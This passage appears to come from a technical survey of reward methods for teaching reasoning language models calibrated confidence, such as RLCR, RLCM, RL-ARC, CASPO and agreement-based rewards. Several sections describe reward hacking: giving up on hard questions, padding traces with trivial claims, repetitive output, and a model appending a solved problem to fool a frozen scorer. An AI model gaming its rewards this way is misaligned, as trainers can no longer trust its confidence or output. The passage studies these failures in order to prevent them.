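| MATH-500-Numeric (competition maths) | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| MultiArith (arithmetic in words) | 0.9 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Feng and colleagues trained the models on the test questions, though without the answers, so these gains may not carry over to new questions. They leave checking this for future work.

They attribute the gains to the weights. A response that fits the group's answer has a high r and gets a small update, while one that doesn't fit gets a large update, which they say pushes the model towards the group. But according to the formulas, training on a response makes that response more likely, and the group's answer affects only the size of the update. A response with r = 6 gets a weight of 0.12, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73, so the model learns most strongly to repeat the responses that conflict with the group.

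A small example makes the direction clear. Suppose the group's answer is 155, and a model gives 155 with probability 0.6 and 165 with probability 0.4. Training on a response of 155 raises the log-odds of 155 in proportion to 0.4, and training on 165 lowers them in proportion to 0.6. With the weights above, the average push on the log-odds of 155 is:

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.73 × 0.6 ≈ −0.15

The two terms would cancel if their weights were equal, but with these weights the model moves away from the group's answer. The appendix describes the same rule, so a misprint is unlikely, although the code could differ from the description. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that a model's ability never falls.

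The accuracy gains must then have some other source, possibly the exchange of answers. The last model in each round trains at full weight on an answer it wrote after reading the others, and every model can take that position in some round. The method beat ordinary self-training and training on majority-vote answers in all nine comparisons, but no comparison changed only the weights. Running the same procedure with equal weights, and again with the sign of r reversed, would show whether the peer-prediction part helps, hurts or has no effect.

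In the sequential format, the last model may copy a persuasive mistake made by the first. The mistaken response then predicts the group's answer very well, so a high r can mean that the response influenced the group, whether or not it was right.

### A version for single steps

Both methods score whole answers. The following design for single-step claims is a proposal based on the results above, and we know of no published test of it.

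Several models must receive the same claim, worded so that it makes sense without the trace it came from. In the problem about James's cards, the claim could be "after losing 8 water cards and buying 14 grass cards, James has 96 cards". Each model gets the original question and the claim, but no other model's trace or confidence. If they all read a trace that gives the total as 90 + 14 = 104, several may accept that total for the same bad reason, and their agreement will count as evidence that they are well informed.

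Models may also agree because they tend to accept whatever claim they see. To prevent this, one can show each model either the claim or its negation, chosen by a separate coin toss, and reverse the answers given to the negation. Two models that accept everything will then produce unrelated reports and receive no reward.

The score also depends on which claims are grouped together. Suppose two models accept every arithmetic claim and reject every guess about history, without reading any of them closely. If the claims are split evenly between the two kinds, the models score 0.69. Estimating the probabilities separately for each kind reduces their score to zero.

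Each model should report a probability, because a verdict of true or false would hide how sure it is. One could then group a model's reports into ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and count how often a peer gives the claims in each range more than 0.5:

payment = log(peer's share of that verdict in this range ÷ peer's share of that verdict overall)

This scoring method rewards a model for separating claims its peers accept from claims they reject. It can't test calibration, because the model's score would stay the same if it changed every confidence of 0.9 to 0.6 and kept those claims in a separate group.

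Scoring the probability directly against a peer's verdict would not solve this, because the peer's mistakes would make a calibrated model look overconfident. Surrogate scoring rules can correct for this if the peer's error rates are known. With three models, one can estimate these rates from how often each pair agrees, provided that each model is better than chance, is equally accurate on true and false claims, and makes its errors independently. Write a₁ for the accuracy of model 1 and g₁₂ for the share of claims on which models 1 and 2 agree:

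(2a₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1) × (2g₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2g₂₃ − 1)

If all three models are right 80% of the time, each pair agrees on 68% of claims, and the formula correctly gives 80%. Suppose models 1 and 2 are copies, so they always agree. The formula gives 100% accuracy for each copy and 68% for the independent model, although all three are still right 80% of the time. Correcting the scores with these rates would push the independent model towards the copies' mistakes.

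Measuring shared errors before choosing the peers is therefore worthwhile. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which is the share of cases with the same wrong answer from both models, among cases where at least one of the two is wrong. On true-or-false claims, two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would score 0.04 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.11, and two identical models would score 1. The measure requires some claims with known answers, and models that err independently on those may still share misconceptions about claims that nobody can check.

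The design would also need many claims, because most steps in a trace are true. For two independent models with 80% accuracy, the average score falls from 0.07 when half the claims are true to about 0.013 when 90% are. Even if the probabilities were already known, distinguishing the lower score from zero by three standard errors would take about 1,400 independent claims, compared with about 250 for the higher score.

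## Training with rewards for calibrated steps

Reasoning models are usually trained on questions with known final answers but no labels for the steps. The model attempts each question several times, a program checks its final answers against the key, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, this reward does nothing to discourage overconfidence.

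### Rewarding accuracy and honesty together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. In their method, called RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (q − y)²

At first sight, a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer is right with probability p. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so:

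Expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

= p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², so greater accuracy also increases it. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, one with an even chance of being correct earns 0.25 on average, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.81.

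The argument fails for a logarithmic penalty. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes:

p + p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 ≈ −0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a surely wrong answer. It is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65, so on hard questions the model gets a higher expected reward by giving a surely wrong answer than by trying.

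*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward as RLCR in a different way. It starts with users who want an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining to answer earns 2t − 1. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives 2qy − q², which is RLCR's formula multiplied out. The reward therefore suits a model whose users differ widely in how much risk they accept. Wu and colleagues also tried putting t in the prompt and rewarding the model for declining at the right times, but the model hardly responded to changes in t.

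Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table also gives averages for six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
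| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training for correctness alone, the model seems to have reported nearly 100% confidence on everything, since its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate. RLCR corrected this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. It did less to help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score with RLCR was 0.21, while a constant confidence of 0.62 would have scored 0.24. Also, a missing paragraph is a clearer reason for doubt than most reasoning steps provide.

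On maths problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, matching the separate classifier's ECE, but the classifier had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). First training the model on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and used fewer than half as many tokens. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

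### Which rewards a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general when giving up pays. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If the scheme is proper, a model with honest confidence c expects:

c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c)

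The slope of this expression is f(c) − g(c). Becoming more accurate therefore always increases the expected reward, as long as a right answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one with the same confidence. Because f rises with confidence and g falls, it is enough to check this condition at confidences near 0.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the Brier penalty. At confidence 0, a right answer gets 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0, so k must be at most 1 to keep the wrong answer from scoring higher. RLCR sets k to 1. With a logarithmic penalty, the reward for a right answer falls to minus infinity as confidence approaches 0, so a wrong answer can score higher than a right one however small the weight, unless confidence has a lower bound.

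Tan and colleagues tested 13 reward functions on small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two of the sources at random:

| Reward | Does giving up ever pay? | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier penalty (RLCR) | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier penalty | Yes, if p is below 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
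| Correctness − logarithmic penalty | Yes, if p is below 0.65 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | Yes, always | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model answered some questions with confidences of 60 or 70 out of 100 and replied "Unknown" to others with a confidence of 0. Average accuracy could hide this behaviour, because the loss is concentrated on hard questions. The model also doesn't exploit this loophole on every dataset. The same reward barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems (75.2% against 75.5% at medium difficulty) but reduced it to nearly zero on another. A successful trial on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

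Even RLCR's reward provides little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success, p, from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, p², compared with 0.1 under the plain correctness reward. This may be why Qwen3-4B declined to answer 25% of the hard questions after training with RLCR's reward, compared with 6% after training for correctness alone. Its accuracy on the hard questions was also lower with RLCR's reward, at 18.9% compared with 21.3%.

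Some runs failed for a different reason. Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy improved. In one response, the model named the right production company, explained that a source stated the fact directly, and then gave a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think the model had mistaken the 0 to 100 scale for a 0 to 10 scale.

The reward could have reinforced this mistake. When the chance of success is below 0.525, reporting 0.1 is closer to the truth than reporting 0.95, and the model's accuracy on this dataset was only about 42%. But a run rewarded for correctness alone also got stuck, so the reward can't fully explain the mistake. Tan and colleagues left these runs out of their main results, and most repeats from the same starting point went normally. Anyone training with such a reward should do more than one run and compare the stated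 numbers with the written analysis.

### Why the same reward fails for steps

The p² argument assumes that the question comes from the dataset. In a reasoning trace, the model chooses which claims to make. If its stated confidence matches the probability p that a claim is true, the expected Brier penalty for that claim is p(1 − p). This is 0.21 for a claim with a 70% chance of being true and almost 0 for "30 is less than 40". The easiest way to reduce the penalty is therefore to write obviously true claims, or obviously false ones with a confidence of 0.

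A correctness reward for each claim doesn't close this loophole. Suppose a trace has five useful claims, each with a 0.7 chance of being true, and the model can add 15 trivial ones or write only those:

| Reward with honest confidence | 5 useful claims | 5 useful and 15 trivial | 15 trivial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Brier penalty | −1.05 | −1.05 | 0 |
| Average Brier penalty | −0.21 | −0.05 | 0 |
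| Total of correctness − Brier penalty | 2.45 | 17.45 | 15 |
| Average of correctness − Brier penalty | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1 |

Under three of the four rewards, the highest-scoring trace contains only trivial claims. Under the other, a model can raise its score by padding the trace. Rewarding correct final answers as well reduces these problems, because a model that leaves out necessary work will get more answers wrong. But the model could still pad its trace, make its claims vaguer ("the total is around 100"), or put the uncertain work in passages that don't count as claims.

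One remedy is to score claims that the model did not choose. During training, it could give its confidence in steps from other models' solutions, such as those that people labelled for Lightman and colleagues. The model then has no influence over p(1 − p), so it can improve its score only by forecasting better. However, good calibration on other models' steps may not carry over to the model's own.

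Another approach is to compare confidences only within the same claim. The trainer fixes the claim, samples several confidences for it, and subtracts their average penalty from each confidence's penalty. This removes the p(1 − p) term, which is the same for all of them. The update should then change only the probabilities of the confidence tokens, because if it also changed those of the claim's tokens, the training signal could still affect which claims the model writes.

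A third option is to pay for improvement over a reference forecaster, such as a frozen copy of the model. If the reference gives the claim a confidence r, the expected reward is:

(r − p)² − (q − p)²

Trivial claims earn no reward because the reference also gets them right. But the model can increase its reward by writing claims that mislead the reference, so this method works best when something other than the model selects the claims. All three remedies need a label for each scored claim, and any substitute label introduces its own errors.

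### Learning step confidence from the final answer

Wu and colleagues avoid step labels by combining the confidences of all the claims in a solution into one number. They then apply RLCR's reward to this number and the final answer. They tried two ways of combining the confidences:

product: q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

minimum: q = the smallest of q₁, …, qₙ

If a wrong solution has ten claims with a confidence of 0.8 each, their product is 0.11. That is a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution, so a reward based on the product barely penalizes the ten overconfident claims. If the reward used the minimum instead, at least one claim would need a confidence of 0.11 to get the same result, which encourages the model to identify its weakest step.

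A reward based on the product or the minimum of the step confidences doesn't determine the individual confidences. If two claims have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, swapping them leaves the product unchanged, so the reward is the same whichever claim is doubtful. With the minimum, only the lowest confidence affects the reward, so the others can take any higher value. Both versions also reward high confidence in a false step when the final answer is right.

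Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. GPT-5 labelled the claims, with access to the correct final answers. The calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE, and the last column gives the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the share of true claims:

| Model | True claims | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
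|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Trained with the product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Trained with the minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.251 | 0.249 |

Training on final answers alone made the model much better at ranking its claims, and using the minimum worked better than using the product. The confidences are still poor probabilities, since even the better version's Brier score is no lower than it would be if every claim got the same confidence. But its AUROC is 0.788, so using a small labelled sample to correct the confidences should help considerably.

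The same paper tests the critic, a second network that some forms of reinforcement learning train to predict the final reward from any point in the text. For whole answers on BeyondAIME, the critic had a calibration error of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for stated confidence trained with the Brier reward. Within a solution, however, its predicted reward fell when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it. Because the critic predicts the final reward rather than whether each step is correct, even a good critic is a poor guide to which step is false.

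### RLCM: rewarding a gap between good and bad prefixes

RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin) makes prefix success its target and samples new answers partway through each trace. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, describe a procedure with four parts:

1. Cut the trace at preset token counts, so that the model does not choose where to be scored.
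2. At each cut, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and sample four immediate answers. The share that are right is the target for that prefix.
3. Train a small probe to predict this share from the model's activations at the cut. The probe's training does not change the model itself.
4. Train the model with a reward for the final answer and a smaller reward for the gap between the probe's confidences in good and bad prefixes.

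A prefix counts as good if at least two of its four forced answers are right. The full reward is:

gap = average confidence in good prefixes − average confidence in bad prefixes

reward = (1 if the final answer is right, −1 if it is wrong) + 0.1 × gap

Suppose the probe gives 0.2 and 0.4 to two bad prefixes, and 0.6 and 0.8 to two good ones. The gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which adds 0.04 to the reward. If a trace has no bad prefixes, the missing average counts as zero, so the gap is the average confidence in the good ones.

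The targets differ slightly from ordinary prefix success because the model has to answer immediately. A sound first step on a long problem may get a target of 0, even though the model would reach the right answer if it kept reasoning. Like all rollout labels, these targets also don't show whether the latest step is true.

The gap reward is not a proper scoring rule. If two prefixes have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, calibrated confidences give a gap of 0.2, while confidences of 1 and 0 give a gap of 1. The probe's training counteracts this exaggeration because it uses the logarithmic score, which favours accurate probabilities. The model can widen the gap only by changing its text and activations so that the probe distinguishes the prefixes more sharply. Calibration therefore depends on the probe adapting quickly enough to these changes.

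Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems. The table gives the ECE for confidence in final answers:

| Test | Before training (probe) | Correctness only (probe) | RLCR (stated) | RLCM (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.065 | 0.133 |
| AMC | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.205 | 0.068 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.243 | 0.061 |
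| AIME 2025 | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.321 | 0.123 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.091 |

RLCM had the lowest average ECE, and its average accuracy of 61.8% was close to the 62.1% from training for correctness alone. However, it did worse than correctness-only training on AMC, a set of easier competition problems, in both ECE and accuracy (78.5% against 79.8%). It also did worse than RLCR on MATH-500. Its ECE was clearly lower than the original model's only on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each.

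The comparison between RLCR and RLCM changes both the training method and the measure of confidence, because RLCR's figures come from stated confidence and RLCM's from a probe. The RLCR run also seems to have gone badly. Its accuracy on GPQA's four-option questions was 17.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper also reports a mean confidence of 0.23 for RLCR, but RLCR's calibration error came entirely from overconfidence on all eight tests, which implies mean confidences between 0.58 and 0.95. Either the 0.23 comes from other data or one of the figures is wrong.

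The comparison with correctness-only training is also confounded, because the two probes were trained differently. Wang and colleagues trained RLCM's probe together with the model over 600 updates, but they fitted the correctness-only model's probe after the model was trained, for up to 100 steps on about 10,000 prefixes from 80 problems.

An ablation with the same kind of probe in every version gives better evidence. It varies where the calibration reward applies and what form it takes:

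| Calibration reward | OlympiadBench ECE | AIME 2024 ECE | AIME 2025 ECE | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty, final answer only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 | 36.6% |
| Confidence bonus, right final answers only | 0.126 | 0.122 | 0.201 | 32.8% |
| Brier penalty at each cut | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 | 35.0% |
| Gap between good and bad prefixes (RLCM) | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 | 36.0% |

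Applying the Brier penalty at intermediate cuts in the reasoning, instead of at the final answer, nearly halved ECE on AIME 2025. Replacing the penalty with the gap reward improved calibration further on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, but hardly at all on AIME 2024. These results are stronger evidence for scoring confidence during the reasoning than for the gap reward specifically.

None of these versions trains the probe with the model but leaves out the calibration reward. That control is needed because how the probe is trained may affect ECE as much as the reward does. The first version had worse ECE on all three tests than the correctness-only model, whose probe was fitted separately (0.317 against 0.195 on AIME 2025).

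Wang and colleagues also measured calibration at the intermediate cuts, where RLCM had the lowest average ECE at nearly every reasoning length. When they chose an answer by vote among several attempts, weighting the votes by confidence raised RLCM's average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. The same weighting raised accuracy by 0.4 points for correctness-only training and lowered it by 0.8 points for RLCR.

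### RL-ARC: a second confidence for the reasoning

RL-ARC adds one confidence for the whole chain of reasoning to the usual confidence in the answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model to state both numbers. Writing a for the answer confidence and r for the reasoning confidence, they subtract a further penalty from RLCR's reward:

right answer: λ₁ × (a − r)²

wrong answer: λ₂ × r²

The first term discourages high confidence in a right answer when confidence in the reasoning behind it is low. The second discourages confidence in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Neither term uses a label for whether the reasoning is correct, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer earns the full reward if confidence in both the argument and the answer is high.

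The extra terms also mean that honest reports no longer earn the most. If both weights equal λ and the answer is right with probability p, the best reports are:

a = p ÷ (1 + λ × p(1 − p))

r = p × a

With λ = 1 and a probability p = 0.5 of a correct answer, the reward is highest when the model reports a confidence of 0.4 in its answer and 0.2 in its reasoning. Greater accuracy still raises the reward, but so does underconfidence. The reasoning confidence that maximizes the reward depends only on the probability of a correct answer, so it isn't the probability that the reasoning is sound.

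Lee and Lee trained three models on maths and tested them on six sets of other questions:

| Model | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

RL-ARC was also slightly more accurate than RLCR in all three cases. But AUROC improved for only one model, so most of the benefit came from lowering confidence overall rather than from recognising wrong answers. A reward that favours underconfidence can look good on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident.

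However, the formula doesn't fully explain the results. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty for wrong answers alone gave an ECE of 0.15, slightly better than both penalties together. In theory, this penalty alone should push the reasoning confidence to 0 and leave the answer confidence unchanged. Perhaps training a model to report lower confidence in its reasoning also lowers its confidence in its answers. Lee and Lee also report better calibration for the reasoning, but they used a language model to judge whether the reasoning was correct, and they acknowledge that such judgements can be wrong.

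### CASPO: training on pairs of steps

CASPO trains on individual steps and uses the model's token probabilities as its confidence signal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, average this entropy over the step, and treat low entropy as high confidence. They then build pairs of steps for the same prefix:

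- If a step is correct and the model was confident, they leave it out.
- If a step is correct but the model was unsure, they prefer it to a competing step that the model found likely.
- If a step is wrong, they prefer a correct step to it.

Direct preference optimization trains the model on these pairs by raising the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. The process then repeats with new steps from the updated model.

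On MATH-500, CASPO reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 0.184 to 0.081 and raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 76.6%. Ordinary preference training reached an ECE of 0.142 and an accuracy of 71.2%. The change within traces was larger. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct and incorrect steps had nearly the same average entropy before training (0.38 and 0.42), but afterward the averages were 0.22 for correct steps and 0.88 for incorrect ones.

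These results show that training can make token probabilities far more useful for finding bad steps. They don't provide a calibrated probability for each step, because entropy has no fixed relation to the chance of being right and the ECE was measured on MATH-500 answers rather than individual steps. The preference pairs also only record which option is better, so they don't reward calibration.

CASPO needs no outside judge after training, but its training labels come from one. The paper's method description says that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct checks whether each step is correct, while a later passage says that it only verifies final answers. The difference matters because the two kinds of labels contain different errors. Two of the three main models in the experiments belong to the same Qwen2.5 family as the judge, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that the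 entropy signal keeps training stable when the judge is occasionally wrong. But entropy only determines which of the steps judged correct are included. If the judge accepts a false step that the model was unsure about, CASPO trains the model to write that step more confidently.

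## Training on the model's own agreement, and how it fails

A model can train without checked answers by using how often its own attempts at a question agree. One way is to train a separate predictor to estimate this agreement, leaving the model that writes the answers unchanged. Another is to reward the model when its attempts agree. The predictor can't change how often the attempts agree, so it can reduce its error only by estimating the rate better. But a model rewarded for agreement can increase its reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

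### Predicting agreement from a single answer

Measuring agreement precisely takes many samples per question. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, need only two samples per question in advance and one when the model is in use. In their method, BASC, the model answers each of a few hundred unlabelled questions twice, and the researchers record B = 1 if the answers match and B = 0 if they don't. One B says little about one question, but the noise cancels over many answers that share a score u, such as a similar average token probability:

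average of B at score u = average agreement rate at score u

If 74 of 100 answers with token probabilities near 0.9 are matches, a new answer with a similar probability gets a confidence of 0.74. When a group with higher scores has fewer matches than the group below it, BASC merges the two, so confidence never falls as the score rises. The score can also come from a probe trained to predict B.

Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on two maths datasets and three sets of factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. They used 400 questions from each dataset for fitting and 600 for testing. The last two columns average over all 36 combinations:

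| Method | ECE, maths | ECE, factual questions | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| BASC with token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC with a probe | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 more samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same probe method, true labels | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

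On maths, BASC was nearly as well calibrated as the same method with true labels. On factual questions it was clearly worse, and so was agreement measured over 100 samples. More sampling won't close the gap, because agreement differs from accuracy on these questions.

Using token probabilities as the score takes little compute, but the calibration transferred poorly between the two maths datasets. When the researchers fitted BASC on one and tested it on the other, this version had an ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of unadjusted token probabilities. The probe version had an ECE of 0.095.

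All these tests used final answers. For reasoning steps, the same approach would need one resampled step per prefix instead of about ten, but it would still give high confidence to errors that the model carries forward from earlier steps.

### When the model repeats a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. Two attempts match 0.9² = 81% of the time, so a confidence based on agreement averages 9 points too low. On another question, the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and never the right one. Two attempts again match 81% of the time, but the accuracy is zero. A mixture of such questions gives these results:

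| Share of questions with a repeated wrong answer | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The agreement rate is the same in every row, so only checked answers can show which row applies. In the middle row, the average confidence is right only because two opposite errors cancel. BASC has a proof that its confidences approach the true agreement rates as the number of questions grows, but Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor may inherit the errors of a consistently wrong model.

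### Why rewarding agreement makes a model surer

The simplest reward for agreement is a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and let β be the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update is:

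new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, and a model gives the wrong answer 165 with probability 0.6 and the right answer 155 with probability 0.4. Over three updates, the probability of 165 rises to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97, so accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.03. Because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, the same updates would have raised accuracy to 0.97 if 155 had started at 0.6.

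Each step of real training moves the model only part of the way toward always giving its original majority answer. He et al. prove that the model still gets there if the majority answer never changes and every update makes that answer more likely. Its accuracy on the training questions then equals the accuracy of its first majority votes. Agreement is 100% on both right and wrong answers, so it can no longer be used to measure confidence.

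The researchers also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward for low entropy. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether it was right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

Rewarding confidence can work well at first. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with a method called Intuitor, whose only reward is self-certainty. This measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. With V possible tokens, each with its own probability p, it is the average over the response of:

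−(1 ÷ V) × Σ log(V × p)

With four possible tokens, the value is 0 if all are equally likely, 0.43 if one has probability 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 maths problems:

| Reward | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting what code returns) |
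|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In maths, Intuitor came within about three points of training on true answers, and it did better on code. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to respond in the right format. A smaller model that had mostly produced gibberish went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, a jump too large to be new mathematical ability. Intuitor also made self-certainty better at separating right answers from wrong ones on MATH500, although it rose overall.

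When He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with the majority-vote reward, accuracy initially matched or beat the result of training on true answers, but then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. Self-certainty, the reward Intuitor uses, was one of the two that degraded most slowly, but it still degraded, so Intuitor might also have declined in longer runs.

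*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced the collapse to wrong majority votes. In tests on three Qwen3 models, the votes became less accurate before the models' performance dropped sharply. Each wrong vote made the wrong answer more common, which led to more wrong votes. When the researchers excluded the wrong votes, training remained stable.

Adding some true labels helped only if the researchers chose the questions carefully. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests:

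| Training labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True labels for 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE is the researchers' method for choosing which questions to label. It keeps majority votes that look reliable, requests true labels where a correction would change the training signal most, and drops the remaining questions. The researchers measure this change by standardizing the rewards within each group of attempts, then calculating the distance between the rewards based on the vote and those based on the true answer. If five of eight attempts share a wrong answer, the distance is 5.3 when two of the other three are right and 2.8 when none is. A true label is therefore most useful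 when some of the model's attempts are already right.

Dropping doubtful votes matters too. Training only on the random 20% with true labels worked better than adding majority votes for the rest.

Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps when training on 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. Accuracy on two competition tests rose even when nearly all the majority votes on 32 training problems were wrong. They attribute this to the model memorizing a few answers without changing much elsewhere. Training on a few problems can therefore improve a model's general performance while making it certain of wrong answers to those problems.

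### How the reward changes the text of a trace

When the reward depends on token probabilities, a model can increase it by changing how it writes. He and colleagues compared five rewards and found three patterns of failure:

| Reward | Failure |
|---|---|
| Product of the token probabilities | Responses became very short |
| Low entropy, averaged over tokens (two versions) | The model repeated itself |
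| Self-certainty or majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |

The first two follow from the formulas. A product of probabilities shrinks with every extra token, so short responses score higher. An average can instead favor longer responses. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.4, adding 100 tokens of predictable repetition with almost no entropy lowers the average to about 0.2.

A model can also exploit a fixed scorer. Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its reward, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. The exploit did not appear when the scorer changed along with the model.

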